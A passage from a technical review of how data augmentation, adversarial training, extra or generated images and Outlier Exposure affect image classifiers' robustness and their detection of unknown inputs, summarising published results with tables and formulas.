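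CutMix and label smoothing caused most of the decline in detection with the maximum logit. Xiong and colleagues generally use "mixup" for the combination of mixup and CutMix, which hides a large difference between them. At the strengths torchvision uses, mixup alone lowered detection performance by only half a point, while CutMix lowered it by 4.5 points without improving accuracy.

Torchvision uses mixup at a low strength (α = 0.2). At α = 1 the AUROC fell to 84.7%, and at α = 10, where most blends weight the two images nearly equally, it fell to 81.8%. CutMix also did more harm at higher strengths. The researchers say label smoothing did too, but their figures do not show a steady decline. The AUROC was 84.0% at a smoothing strength of 0.1, 84.7% at 0.5 and 81.3% at 0.95.

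RegMixup behaves differently because it also trains on unmixed images with their original labels, which keeps raising the largest logit. At α = 10, its AUROC was 87.0%, the same as with the older recipe. At α = 0.2, it was only 81.5%, so the extra training on unmixed images does not always prevent a drop in AUROC.

On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, edits that keep the label clearly helped. TrivialAugment raised the AUROC of the maximum logit from 89.3% to 93.7%, consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that such augmentation can improve detection. The full newer recipe left the maximum logit's AUROC on CIFAR-10 roughly unchanged and raised the nearest-neighbour AUROC from 91.8% to 95.0%. The large losses on ImageNet therefore do not occur on every dataset.

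### Why distance-based detectors suffer less

Soft labels affect the logits most strongly, and the effect weakens as it propagates back to earlier layers during training. The nearest-neighbour detector uses only the features, so it avoids most of the damage. In the single-change experiments, no change lowered its performance by more than 1.4 points, and label smoothing lowered it less than random erasing did.

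The next table compares detectors on the two torchvision versions of ResNet-50. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a measure of how similar the test image is to training images. The last column gives results after Xiong and colleagues retrained only the final layer. The maximum probability figure for the older network comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested the same network.

| Detector | Older recipe | Newer recipe | Newer recipe, final layer refitted |
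|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 80.6% | 77.0% | 81.6% |
| Maximum logit | 83.0% | 72.8% | 83.1% |
| Energy | 82.7% | 52.9% | 81.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.6% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| NNGuide | 86.7% | 65.8% | 77.5% |

With the newer recipe, the energy score was hardly better than guessing. This may be because the score adds the most to the maximum logit when the classifier is unsure, as it often is for unknown images. When known and unknown images differ little in maximum logit, this addition can cancel the difference. NNGuide also did poorly, despite using features as well, because it includes the energy score.

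However, Krumpl and colleagues found that mixup, CutMix and the newer torchvision recipe progressively compress the classifier's features, and that the torchvision recipe leaves over a hundred times as many feature values near zero. Distances between images remain useful, but detectors that depend on a particular pattern of activity fail. One example is ReAct, which caps unusually high feature values. When its threshold is set to detect 95% of iNaturalist images as unknown, it wrongly flags 17% of ImageNet images after ordinary training and 89% after the torchvision recipe.

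### Refitting the final layer

Since most of the damage is in the logits, Xiong and colleagues retrain only the final layer, which produces them. Their method, AugDelete, passes the training images through the network once, without the augmentations, and stores the features. It then trains the final layer on these features with ordinary labels. Using 10% of the training images brings a large improvement, and using more than about 30% brings no further gain.

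Refitting raised the maximum logit's AUROC on ResNet-50 from 72.8% to 83.1%, while accuracy fell only from 80.9% to 80.3%. The refitted network matches the older one in overall AUROC, but it does better on hard unknown images (78.7% against 76.5%) and worse on easy ones (87.5% against 89.6%). At the cut-off that catches 95% of unknown images, it wrongly flags 63% of known images, compared with 53% for the older network. NNGuide remains well below its old level because refitting does not change the features. Fine-tuning the whole network for the same number of epochs gave no clear further gain.

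A second method, AugRevise, changes the training itself. It drops label smoothing, keeps the augmentations that do not change labels, and trains on both ordinary and blended images. An extra loss term keeps the logits of blended images below those of ordinary ones. The term uses λ, one image's share of the blend, to set a target for the sum of exponentials in the energy score.

Σₖ exp(zₖ) for the blend = max(λ, 1 − λ) · Σₖ exp(zₖ) for the ordinary image

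For an equal blend, the target is half the sum for an ordinary image. The idea is that blends have logits similar to those of unknown images, so a network that separates blends from ordinary images should also separate unknown images from known ones. The last step is to refit the final layer.

Training a ResNet-50 this way for 100 epochs gave an AUROC of 84.8% with the maximum logit, better than either torchvision version, but an accuracy of only 77.7%. The newer torchvision network had trained for 600 epochs. Fine-tuning it with AugRevise for ten more gave nearly the same AUROC, 84.6%, and kept accuracy at 79.9%. A developer with an accurate network can therefore recover most of its ability to detect unknown objects without training a new one.

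### Accuracy and detection across 56 networks

The January 2026 comparison of 56 networks and 21 detectors by Krumpl and colleagues contradicts researchers' long-held assumption that a more accurate classifier is also better at detecting unknown objects. All the networks were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in different ways. The eight test sets were the five used by Zhang and colleagues plus handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and synthetic images. The table gives the AUROC for a selection of the networks, averaged over all detectors and test sets, from Krumpl and colleagues' results for each network.

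| Training | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, largest perturbations | 54.6% | 70.6% |
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 89.1% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| RandAugment | 77.7% | 88.8% |
| Mixup | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| Newer torchvision recipe | 80.9% | 74.3% |

Detection improves as accuracy rises to that of the ordinary network, then declines slightly. Only two of the other 55 networks, the AugMix and AutoAugment networks, had a higher average AUROC than the ordinary one, both by less than a point.

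Both trends are weak. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC, which would be 1 if the two always rose together, is 0.38 up to the ordinary network's accuracy and −0.08 above it. Based on the squared correlations, accuracy accounts for about 14% of the variation in AUROC ranks in the lower range and less than 1% in the upper range. Over all networks, the correlation is 0.04. All three correlations are statistically significant, but with thousands of measurements even a negligible correlation can be. Calibration error predicts AUROC only slightly better, with a correlation of −0.17.

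The rise may not be due to accuracy, because most of the less accurate networks were trained adversarially, which could itself weaken detection. Among networks more accurate than the ordinary one, the type of training clearly matters more than accuracy. AugMix, RandAugment and mixup have almost the same accuracy, but mixup's AUROC is about five points lower. Two recipes from timm, another software library, both reach 80.1% accuracy, but their average AUROCs are 84.7% and 75.7%.

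Part of the link between accuracy and detection comes from how the detector works. The maximum probability tends to be low for known images that the classifier gets wrong, which makes them hard to separate from unknown ones. The average AUROC of this detector was 90.7% when the classifier had labelled the known images correctly and 67.7% when it had labelled them wrongly. If these two figures stayed fixed while accuracy rose from 60% to 76%, the overall AUROC would rise from 81.5% to 85.2% because fewer known images would be misclassified. For the nearest-neighbour detector, the two figures are 89.1% and 84.0%. For GRAM, which uses statistics of features from several layers, they are both 89.7%.

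The choice of detector therefore has to suit how the network was trained. In a statistical breakdown of the AUROC figures, the type of unknown image accounted for 34% of the variation. The pairing of network and detector accounted for another 21%, more than the network (10%) or the detector (7%) alone. Several of the best detectors on the ordinary network, including ReAct and ASH, did much worse on others, perhaps because their designers had developed them on ordinary networks, while GRAM lost only 1.7 points on average. For networks trained with mixup, CutMix or similar methods, Krumpl and colleagues recommend either using detectors based on distances or feature statistics, or testing several detectors on the network itself.

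Using a single architecture removes differences in network design and size, but leaves open whether larger or different networks follow the same curve. The 56 networks already existed and differed in several ways at once, so the correlations do not identify causes, unlike the single-change experiments. Krumpl and colleagues also tested four vision transformers, which were more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 but no better at detection.

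Other results suggest that the training recipe may explain part of this. Zhang and colleagues also found that torchvision's transformers were about five points more accurate than the older ResNet-50 but not clearly better at detection, and they suspected that existing detectors suit convolutional networks better. But when Xiong and colleagues refitted the final layers of the same two transformers, the AUROC of the maximum logit rose from 75.9% to 85.9% for one and from 80.2% to 86.0% for the other. Both exceed the older ResNet-50's 83.0%.

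Pretraining can also improve accuracy and detection together. Zhang and colleagues trained a final layer on top of the pretrained transformer DINOv2. The resulting classifier beat a transformer of the same size trained only on ImageNet, both in accuracy and in every detection test. Some of the difference may come from the other network's training recipe rather than from pretraining, and DINOv2's pretraining images may have included some of the supposedly unknown objects.

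## Augmentation and extra images in training against adversarial attack

The augmentation methods described so far give little protection against deliberate attack. Even PixMix only raised accuracy under a weak attack from 3% to 7%. Adversarial training works much better because it attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. Augmentation and extra images can make adversarial training more effective but do not replace it.

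### Training on the worst permitted change

Ordinary training adjusts network weights to reduce the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause.

minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here θ stands for the weights of the network f, x for an image and y for its label. The attacker's change δ may shift each colour value by at most ε. The attacker chooses δ to maximise the loss, and the developer chooses θ to minimise that maximum.

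The program searches for this worst change with projected gradient descent, the attack that testers also use. A typical version for CIFAR-10 works as follows.

1. It adds a small random change to the training image.
2. For each colour value, it calculates whether raising or lowering the value would increase the loss.
3. It moves every value by 2/255 in the harmful direction, and brings back any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original.
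4. It repeats the second and third steps ten times in all.
5. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on the resulting image.

The ten attack steps make each training step take about nine times as much computation as usual, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The attack can also miss the change to the image that would raise the loss most. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with provable robustness, points out that adversarial training therefore minimizes only a lower bound on the worst loss and does not guarantee robustness.

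Most of the work described below uses a variant called TRADES, which keeps the ordinary loss on the unaltered image and adds a penalty if the attacker can change the prediction.

total loss = L(p(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL(p(x)‖p(x + δ))

The penalty in TRADES resembles AugMix's consistency loss, which also compares predictions for different versions of an image. AugMix draws its versions at random, while TRADES searches for the version that changes the prediction most. The constant β sets the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unaltered images.

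Random edits are a poor substitute for searching for adversarial changes. Suppose a simple classifier gives each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR image a weight of +1 or −1, adds them up, and decides by the total. An attacker who shifts every value by ε in the harmful direction changes the total by 3,072ε. If each shift goes up or down at random, most cancel out and the typical change is √3,072 · ε, or about 55ε. Fewer than one random change in ten million would have even a tenth of the attacker's effect. Neural networks are more complicated, but Brau and colleagues likewise describe adversarial changes as easy to compute and unlikely to occur by chance.

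### Augmentation without adversarial training

Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much augmentation by itself improves robustness. Earlier papers had reported gains from mixup, CutMix and similar methods, but had always combined them with simpler edits such as flips and rotations. The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with each method alone and in combination, without adversarial training, and varied the probability of augmenting an image from 10% to 100%. One of their attacks could change each colour value by at most 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit.

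Mixup and CutMix, used alone, made the networks clearly easier to attack than no augmentation did, and the effect grew when more images were augmented. Manifold mixup, which blends the network's internal features as well as the labels, also reduced robustness. Cutout reduced it slightly, and images from a generative model made little difference. Rotation, flips and colour changes improved robustness by a large margin. Combining them with mixup or CutMix gave a smaller improvement than using them alone, so these simple edits probably account for the gains that earlier papers attributed to the newer methods.

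Even the better networks remained easy to fool. On CIFAR-10, the attacks caused errors on roughly half of the images or more with every augmentation tested, while random changes of the same size altered the prediction only about 0.3% to 1% of the time. The simple classifier above has the same gap between random and worst-case changes.

### Robust overfitting and weight averaging

Partway through adversarial training, usually soon after the developer lowers the learning rate, accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Researchers call this robust overfitting, and it is mostly absent from ordinary training. Accuracy on unaltered test images continues to improve, so a developer who watches only that figure will not notice the problem.

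The standard remedy was to stop training early. Augmentation slowed the decline in robustness but did not raise its peak, and three papers from 2020 concluded that augmentations beyond random cropping did not help. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that they do help when combined with a running average θ′ of the network's weights θ, updated after each training step.

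θ′ ← 0.999 · θ′ + 0.001 · θ

The average mostly reflects the last thousand or so steps, and the developer uses it as the final network. The table gives the robust accuracy of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255. "Pad and crop" means adding a border to the image and cutting out a random 32 by 32 square.

| Augmentation during adversarial training | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
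|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 49.7% |
| Pad and crop | 53.7% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.5% |

Simple cropping improves results by more than 11 points when the weights are not averaged, so the older conclusion that augmentation does not help applied only to the augmentations that came after cropping. CutMix appears to give no benefit in the first column but is clearly the best in the second.

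Rebuffi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing weight averaging to an ensemble, which helps if its networks are equally good but make different mistakes. With CutMix, robust accuracy stays level late in training instead of falling. On 10,000 test images, three snapshots from one such run each made about 888 errors that neither of the others made. With cropping alone, later snapshots are worse than earlier ones, so including many of them harms the average. This explanation does not obviously cover training with no augmentation, which gained the most from averaging even though nothing limited overfitting.

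For a larger Wide ResNet, CutMix with averaging raised robust accuracy from 57.2% to 60.1%, the best result at the time without outside images. It helped much less on photographs of house numbers, where one image often contains several digits, raising robust accuracy only from 56.8% to 57.3%.

Mixup added only about 0.9 points, and it worked best at a low strength (α = 0.2), which leaves most images nearly unblended. Patches worked best when they were large, about 20 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that adversarial training depends on fine detail, which mixup disturbs across the whole image and a patch disturbs only in the area it covers. In line with this, they found that posterizing images lowered adversarial robustness. Posterizing is one of AugMix's nine edits, so an edit that is part of an effective method against image corruption can still reduce robustness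 to attack.

CutMix thus makes an ordinary network less robust to attack but an adversarially trained one more robust. The results of Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues and of Rebuffi and colleagues are compatible, because in adversarial training the network becomes robust by training on attacked images, and CutMix is needed only to limit overfitting.

### Why robustness takes more images

Another way to limit overfitting is to use more images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a Wide ResNet adversarially on CIFAR-10. It fit the attacked training images almost perfectly, which showed that it had enough capacity to resist attacks. But its accuracy on attacked test images was only 47%, the best published result at the time, compared with about 87% on unaltered test images.

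To find out whether a better algorithm could close this gap, Schmidt and colleagues studied a simple mathematical model with two classes. Each example is a list of d numbers, and each number is the class's average at that position plus random noise. The two classes have opposite averages. They chose the noise level so that one training example is enough for 99% accuracy on unaltered data.

A classifier learned from one example gives each input position a weight that is mostly noise with some signal. On ordinary test data, the errors in the weights mostly cancel out because there are so many positions. An attacker can make them add up by shifting the value at each position so that the error in its weight pushes the classifier toward the wrong answer. Training on more examples averages out the noise in the weights, which leaves the attacker less to exploit.

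The number of examples needed for robustness, n, lies between these limits, where c and c′ are constants.

c · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ · ε²√d

For a fixed attack size, robust learning therefore needs roughly √d times as many examples as ordinary learning. With fewer examples than the lower limit, no learning algorithm does better than guessing on attacked data.

The result depends on the kind of data. In a second model, where every number is +1 or −1, ordinary learning is just as easy as in the first, and a classifier that first rounds its inputs to those values is robust without the extra examples. This may be why handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, are much easier to defend than photographs. Photographs fit neither model exactly, but when Schmidt and colleagues trained on increasingly large subsets of a house-number photograph dataset, accuracy on unaltered images levelled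 off well before robust accuracy did, which is consistent with the first model.

### Half a million extra photographs

Labelling photographs by hand is expensive. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) argued that the extra images need no human labels. A network with ordinary training already labels most CIFAR-10 images correctly, so its labels are good enough to use. It lacks stability when an attacker changes the image slightly, but it can learn that from any relevant picture. They proved that unlabelled examples can close the gap in Schmidt and colleagues' first model, then tested the idea on photographs in three stages.

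1. They took images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 itself had come. Most of its pictures show other things, so they trained a classifier with eleven outputs, one for each CIFAR-10 category and one for "none of these". They kept the 50,000 highest-scoring images per category, or 500,000 in total.
2. A network with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 labelled these images. Such machine-made labels are called pseudo-labels.
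3. They trained the final network adversarially with TRADES on the original 50,000 images and the 500,000 new ones.

CIFAR-10 and the new images came from the same source, so the new images could easily have included near-copies of CIFAR-10 test images. Carmon and colleagues removed every image that was close to one in the test set. Without this filter, part of the gain might have come from training on near-copies of the test images.

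Adding 500,000 images to adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 55.4% to 62.5% and accuracy on unaltered images from 84.9% to 89.7%. The researchers used the strongest attacks they could find in 2019, before RobustBench's four-attack test existed, so these figures are not directly comparable with later ones. When they used the same images for ordinary training, accuracy was 96.4% on unaltered images but zero under attack.

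Pseudo-labels were nearly as good as human labels. On images of house numbers, with perturbations limited to 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% with 73,000 labelled images. It rose to 86.0% with 531,000 more pseudo-labelled images, and to 86.4% when those images had their true labels. On CIFAR-10, training with 8,000 human labels plus the unlabelled images beat training with all 50,000 labels and no extra images.

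The first 100,000 extra images gave about half the benefit of all 500,000, although Carmon and colleagues caution that the best training settings changed with the amount of data. The extra images had to be relevant, but a set in which half were random still helped noticeably. Cutout and AutoAugment on the original images gave essentially no improvement. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), written at the same time, used the same collection of extra images and reached comparable results.

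Rebuffi and colleagues later found that adding 500,000 pseudo-labelled images from the same source eliminated robust overfitting. Weight averaging still improved the result.

### Generated images in place of photographs

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew the dataset, and from 2021 researchers increasingly used generated images. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (an earlier version of Rebuffi and colleagues' paper) and work by Gowal and colleagues, both from 2021, were among the first to do so. The most successful generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from training images and can then turn pure noise into a new image in many small steps.

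In 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues published a recipe now known as DM-AT (diffusion model with adversarial training). With 50 million generated CIFAR-10 images, a large Wide ResNet reached a robust accuracy of 70.7%. A network of the same design had reached 60.1% with CutMix and no extra images. The recipes differ in other ways too, so the comparison is not exact, but the gap of more than ten points is far larger than the three points CutMix had added to simple cropping.

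How to interpret a gain from synthetic images depends on what the generator was trained on. DM-AT's diffusion model uses no real images beyond the classifier's own training set, as Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, so its dog pictures recombine what it learned from 5,000 CIFAR-10 dogs. If such pictures improve the classifier, adversarial training had not made full use of the original 50,000 images. A generator trained on web images could also pass on knowledge of dogs that CIFAR-10 does not contain, much as Carmon and colleagues' photographs did. It might even have learned from the test images or close copies of them, and filtering only the generated pictures cannot rule this out. Results with web-trained generators therefore belong with results that use outside photographs, even if the classifier is trained only on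 synthetic images.

Huang, Chen and Lin doubt that the quality of generated images is the main reason for the improvement, although researchers have mostly credited it. They counted how many independent directions in its features a network needs to keep 99% of its accuracy on unaltered images. A Wide ResNet adversarially trained without generated images needed 14, and one trained with them needed 11. They suggest a link with an earlier finding that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, which might lead the network to rely on fewer and more general features, but they leave the question open.

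### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether still more generated images, larger networks and more computation would solve the problem. They trained eight sizes of Wide ResNet, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven generator settings and varied widely in quality. They then fitted a formula to predict a loss that combines performance on attacked and unaltered test images.

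loss = A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as N grows and the second as D grows. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. B and E depend on image quality, so poor images limit how low the loss can go, however many are used. The formula predicted the losses for two generator settings that the researchers had left out of the fit.

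According to the formula, when the images are good, the network and the training set should grow at about the same rate. With a hundred times the computation, the best network would have about nine times as many weights and train on about eleven times as many images. Earlier record-setting networks were too large and were trained on too few images. A network less than a third the size of the DM-AT record holder, trained with the same computation, reached 71.6%, almost a percentage point more.

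Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a larger network on 300 million different generated images, mixed with real CIFAR-10 images at a ratio of seven to one. It reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% and led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking in April 2026. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still described it as the best result. A smaller network trained on generated images alone reached 71.7%, so the real images are hardly needed once the generator has learned from them.

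The formula predicts that progress will be slow and stop near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record network needed. The researchers estimate that this computation would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the top AI chips of 2024.

To find out why perfect robustness might be impossible, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them. The three people averaged about 64% accuracy. Assuming they would also have recognized every image the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%. They did much better on the unaltered versions of the same 2,629 images, so the attack had made many of them harder for people to recognize.

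The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognizable. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. A limit of 8/255 is evidently large enough to change what a 32-pixel image shows, at least when the attack targets a network that is already robust. With the invalid images removed, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5% and the estimate for people is 96.5%.

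The two estimates of about 90% agree closely, but both are rough. The human estimate comes from three people who worked on the project, and was measured on images altered to fool the network, not human vision. The formula's estimate comes from extending a trend over nine orders of magnitude of computation, and a new training method could change that trend. The evidence that some images are invalid is stronger than the evidence for the exact ceiling. Because of these images, a robust accuracy of 74% understates how close networks are to human performance on this test.

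### Diffusion models as a guide for the classifier

Huang, Chen and Lin propose using a diffusion model's internal features, not just the images it generates. Removing noise from an image requires information about what the image shows, so these features contain useful information about its content. Their method, diffusion representation alignment (DRA), trains the classifier to reproduce the features even under attack.

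For each training image, the program adds a little noise, runs the diffusion model on the noisy image and records the model's features, h. It also attacks the training image and records the classifier's features, f. A small extra network, g, converts f to the same format as h, and the training loss falls as g(f) becomes more similar to h.

total loss = adversarial training loss − λ · cos(g(f), h)

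The cosine is 1 when the two sets of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. After training, the developer discards the diffusion model and the extra network, so the finished classifier runs as fast as before. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255. Networks and training lengths differ between rows, so comparisons are fair only within a row.

| Generated images | Network | Robust accuracy without DRA | Robust accuracy with DRA | Clean accuracy without DRA | Clean accuracy with DRA |
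|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wide ResNet | 55.3% | 57.7% | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| 1 million | Wide ResNet | 63.4% | 64.1% | 91.1% | 92.3% |
| 20 million | Wide ResNet | 67.3% | 67.9% | 92.4% | 93.2% |
| 50 million | Vision transformer | 71.3% | 72.0% | 94.4% | 95.1% |

The method helped in every setting, but its benefit fell from 2.4 points to well under one when generated images were added. The images apparently provide some of the same information as the features. Clean accuracy improved more than robustness in most rows, which is useful because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The best network remains below the 73.71% robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues, who used six times as many generated images, but its clean accuracy is higher.

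Learning from noisy images does not by itself explain the benefit of using a diffusion model's features as a training target. Huang, Chen and Lin replaced those features with ones from a network that had the same design as the diffusion model's encoder but was trained to classify noisy images. With 1 million generated images, robust accuracy fell to 62.6%, lower than with no target at all.

On ImageNet, at a perturbation limit of 4/255, DRA raised the robust accuracy of a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, from 49.4% to 51.8%. Adding four million generated images raised accuracy to 54.3% without DRA and 56.4% with DRA. These networks started from DINOv3, a model pretrained on a very large collection of web images, so the ImageNet results, unlike those on CIFAR-10, use outside photographs.

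Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, tried to avoid adversarial training by training a small classifier on a diffusion model's unchanged features. They reported up to 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the four-attack test behind RobustBench, but 44% for the same classifier under one of those four attacks. The 56% is not reliable, because a combination of attacks cannot do less damage than one of its parts on a fixed network and the same images. A likely reason for the discrepancy is that the method adds random noise to every test image, which can make an attack fail by chance. Huang, Chen and Lin found that robust accuracy dropped substantially under an attack designed to allow for this randomness. With the noise fixed, the features resisted very small changes better than an ordinary network did, but they still needed adversarial training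 to compete at the usual perturbation limits.

### Certified robustness with generated images

All the robust accuracies so far were measured with attacks, so they are upper bounds. A certified defence instead proves that no change below a certain size can alter the prediction. A classifier's certified accuracy, the share of test images that it labels correctly and with such a proof, is a lower bound on its robust accuracy.

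Brau and colleagues describe one approach, which is to build a network whose scores cannot change quickly as the image changes. If the network's Lipschitz constant is L, changing the image by a distance r changes the scores by at most L · r. Proving that a change of that size cannot alter the predicted class then requires only the gap between the two highest scores.

certified distance = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L · √2)

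With L = 1, a gap of 0.5 guarantees that the prediction stays the same under any change to the image of length up to about 0.35, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all colour values. A certified prediction can still be wrong, as when the network classifies a fox as a dog by a wide margin.

Another approach, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. A more one-sided vote can withstand larger changes to the image, but the guarantee holds only with high probability, and each prediction requires many runs of the network. Carmon and colleagues combined smoothing with their 500,000 photographs and gained 3 to 5 points of certified accuracy. For changes of up to 2/255 per colour value, certified accuracy rose from 58.6% to 63.8%. The extra images therefore make the network more robust, rather than just harder for current attacks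 to search.

Generated images also help certified networks. Brau and colleagues report gains of up to 8 points for networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant, and cite a 2025 measurement by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 points. At that rate, a gain of about 5 points takes 50,000 more images when starting from 50,000, but 1.6 million more when starting from 1.6 million. Brau and colleagues conclude that developers probably cannot keep adding images indefinitely.

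### Larger training sets without adversarial training

Many current classifiers start from networks pretrained on hundreds of millions of images or more, but scale alone may not make them robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared the attack success rates of 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attack success rate is the share of images a model classifies correctly before the attack but incorrectly after it.

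Attack success rates were about 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training images, but models trained on more images also tended to be larger. When the researchers fitted both effects together, a tenfold increase in data accounted for a drop of only 0.46 points, compared with 12.5 points for a tenfold increase in model size. Over the whole range of training sets, controlling for model size cuts the estimated improvement from more data from about 13 points to about 2. The best model, a large DINOv2 with an attack success rate of 10.3%, was trained on 142 million selected images. Models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did not beat it, which suggests that the choice of images mattered more than their number.

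These figures are of little use for judging robustness to the other attacks in this comparison. Zimmerli and colleagues used colour changes, geometric patterns laid over the picture, altered objects, and the corruptions and renditions of ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. None of these attacks used the network's gradients to search for its weak points or limited the size of the change. They are closer to distribution shift than to the worst-case changes in RobustBench, and the researchers recommend repeating the study with gradient-based attacks.

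Training on the attack helped here too. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on images overlaid with geometric patterns. The networks were then robust to patterns of other shapes, sizes and angles, but not to the same patterns in new colours.

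## Training a classifier to be unsure about outlier images

Outlier Exposure (2018) trains a network to give low confidence to outlier images, with the aim of making it unsure about other kinds of unknown objects too. This is similar to adversarial training, which gives a network examples of the attacks it should withstand. Outlier Exposure works for many kinds of unknown image, but it may lower accuracy on blurred, snowy or restyled images of known classes.

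### The Outlier Exposure objective

Each training step uses a batch of labelled known images and a batch of unlabelled outliers. The loss has one term for each.

loss = average of −ln p(correct class) over known images + λ · average of H(u, p) over outliers

H(u, p) = −(1/K) · Σₖ ln pₖ

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy. The second is the cross-entropy between the network's prediction p and the uniform distribution u, which gives each of the K known classes a probability of 1/K. This term reaches its minimum, ln K, when p is uniform. The constant λ sets how much weight the outliers get.

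Suppose a classifier for dogs, cats and horses is given a picture of a teapot as an outlier and outputs the probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The outlier loss is −(ln 0.8 + ln 0.1 + ln 0.1) / 3 = 1.609, and its minimum is ln 3 = 1.099. The gradient for each logit is the predicted probability minus 1/3, which gives (0.467, −0.233, −0.233). Training moves the logits in the opposite direction, lowering the one for "dog" and raising those for "cat" and "horse". Subtracting the whole gradient from the logits once would change the prediction to about (0.67, 0.17, 0.17).

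In practice, training adjusts the network's weights, not the logits of a single image. The network uses the same weights for every image, so it also becomes less sure about other images that resemble the teapot. The first term of the loss counteracts this for known images.

In the 2018 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues mostly fine-tuned an already trained Wide ResNet with this loss for ten epochs. To avoid tuning λ on the test sets, they used artificial validation outliers, such as colour-inverted pictures and pictures cut into 16 shuffled tiles, and chose a value of 0.5 for images. The training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images for the CIFAR classifiers and from ImageNet-22K for classifiers of larger images.

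### Detection results

The table gives results for detection by confidence alone. FPR95 here is the share of known images that the detector wrongly flags when its cut-off is set to catch 95% of unknown images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, Tiny ImageNet contains low-resolution images from 200 ImageNet categories, and Places365 contains images of 365 kinds of scene.

| Known classes | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, Outlier Exposure | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, Outlier Exposure |
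|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

The outliers used in training do not have to resemble the unknown objects that appear later. Training the SVHN classifier with natural photographs as outliers lowered its FPR95 on icons and emojis from 11.4% to 0.3%.

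The improvement varied widely between test sets, however. The CIFAR-100 classifier was tested on eight sets of unknown images. On the three that contain computer-generated noise or blobs, the average FPR95 fell from 50% to 14%. On the five that contain photographs and textures, it fell only from 70% to 53%.

Detection improved least when the unknown images closely resembled the known ones. The CIFAR-100 classifier's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 images fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%, and the Places365 classifier's stayed at about 87% on 69 unfamiliar kinds of scene. The Tiny ImageNet classifier was an exception, as its FPR95 on other ImageNet categories fell from 67.3% to 11.6%. However, its training outliers came from the same parent collection as the test images, although they excluded the tested categories.

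Using H(u, p) as the score instead of confidence improves detection further. Confidence depends only on the highest probability, but the loss trains the classifier to make all probabilities equal on outliers, and H(u, p) measures how far they are from that. For example, the predictions (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.199, 0.001) have the same confidence, but H(u, p) is 1.61 for the first and 2.92 for the second. The second is further from uniform, so its image is treated as more familiar. Using H(u, p) lowered the FPR95 from 38.5% to 33.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 28.2% to 19.6% on Places365.

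### Real outliers and generated ones

Before Outlier Exposure, Kimin Lee and colleagues used the same loss with synthetic outliers. They trained the classifier together with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The GAN produced images near the boundaries between the known classes, and the classifier learned to assign low confidence to its predictions on them.

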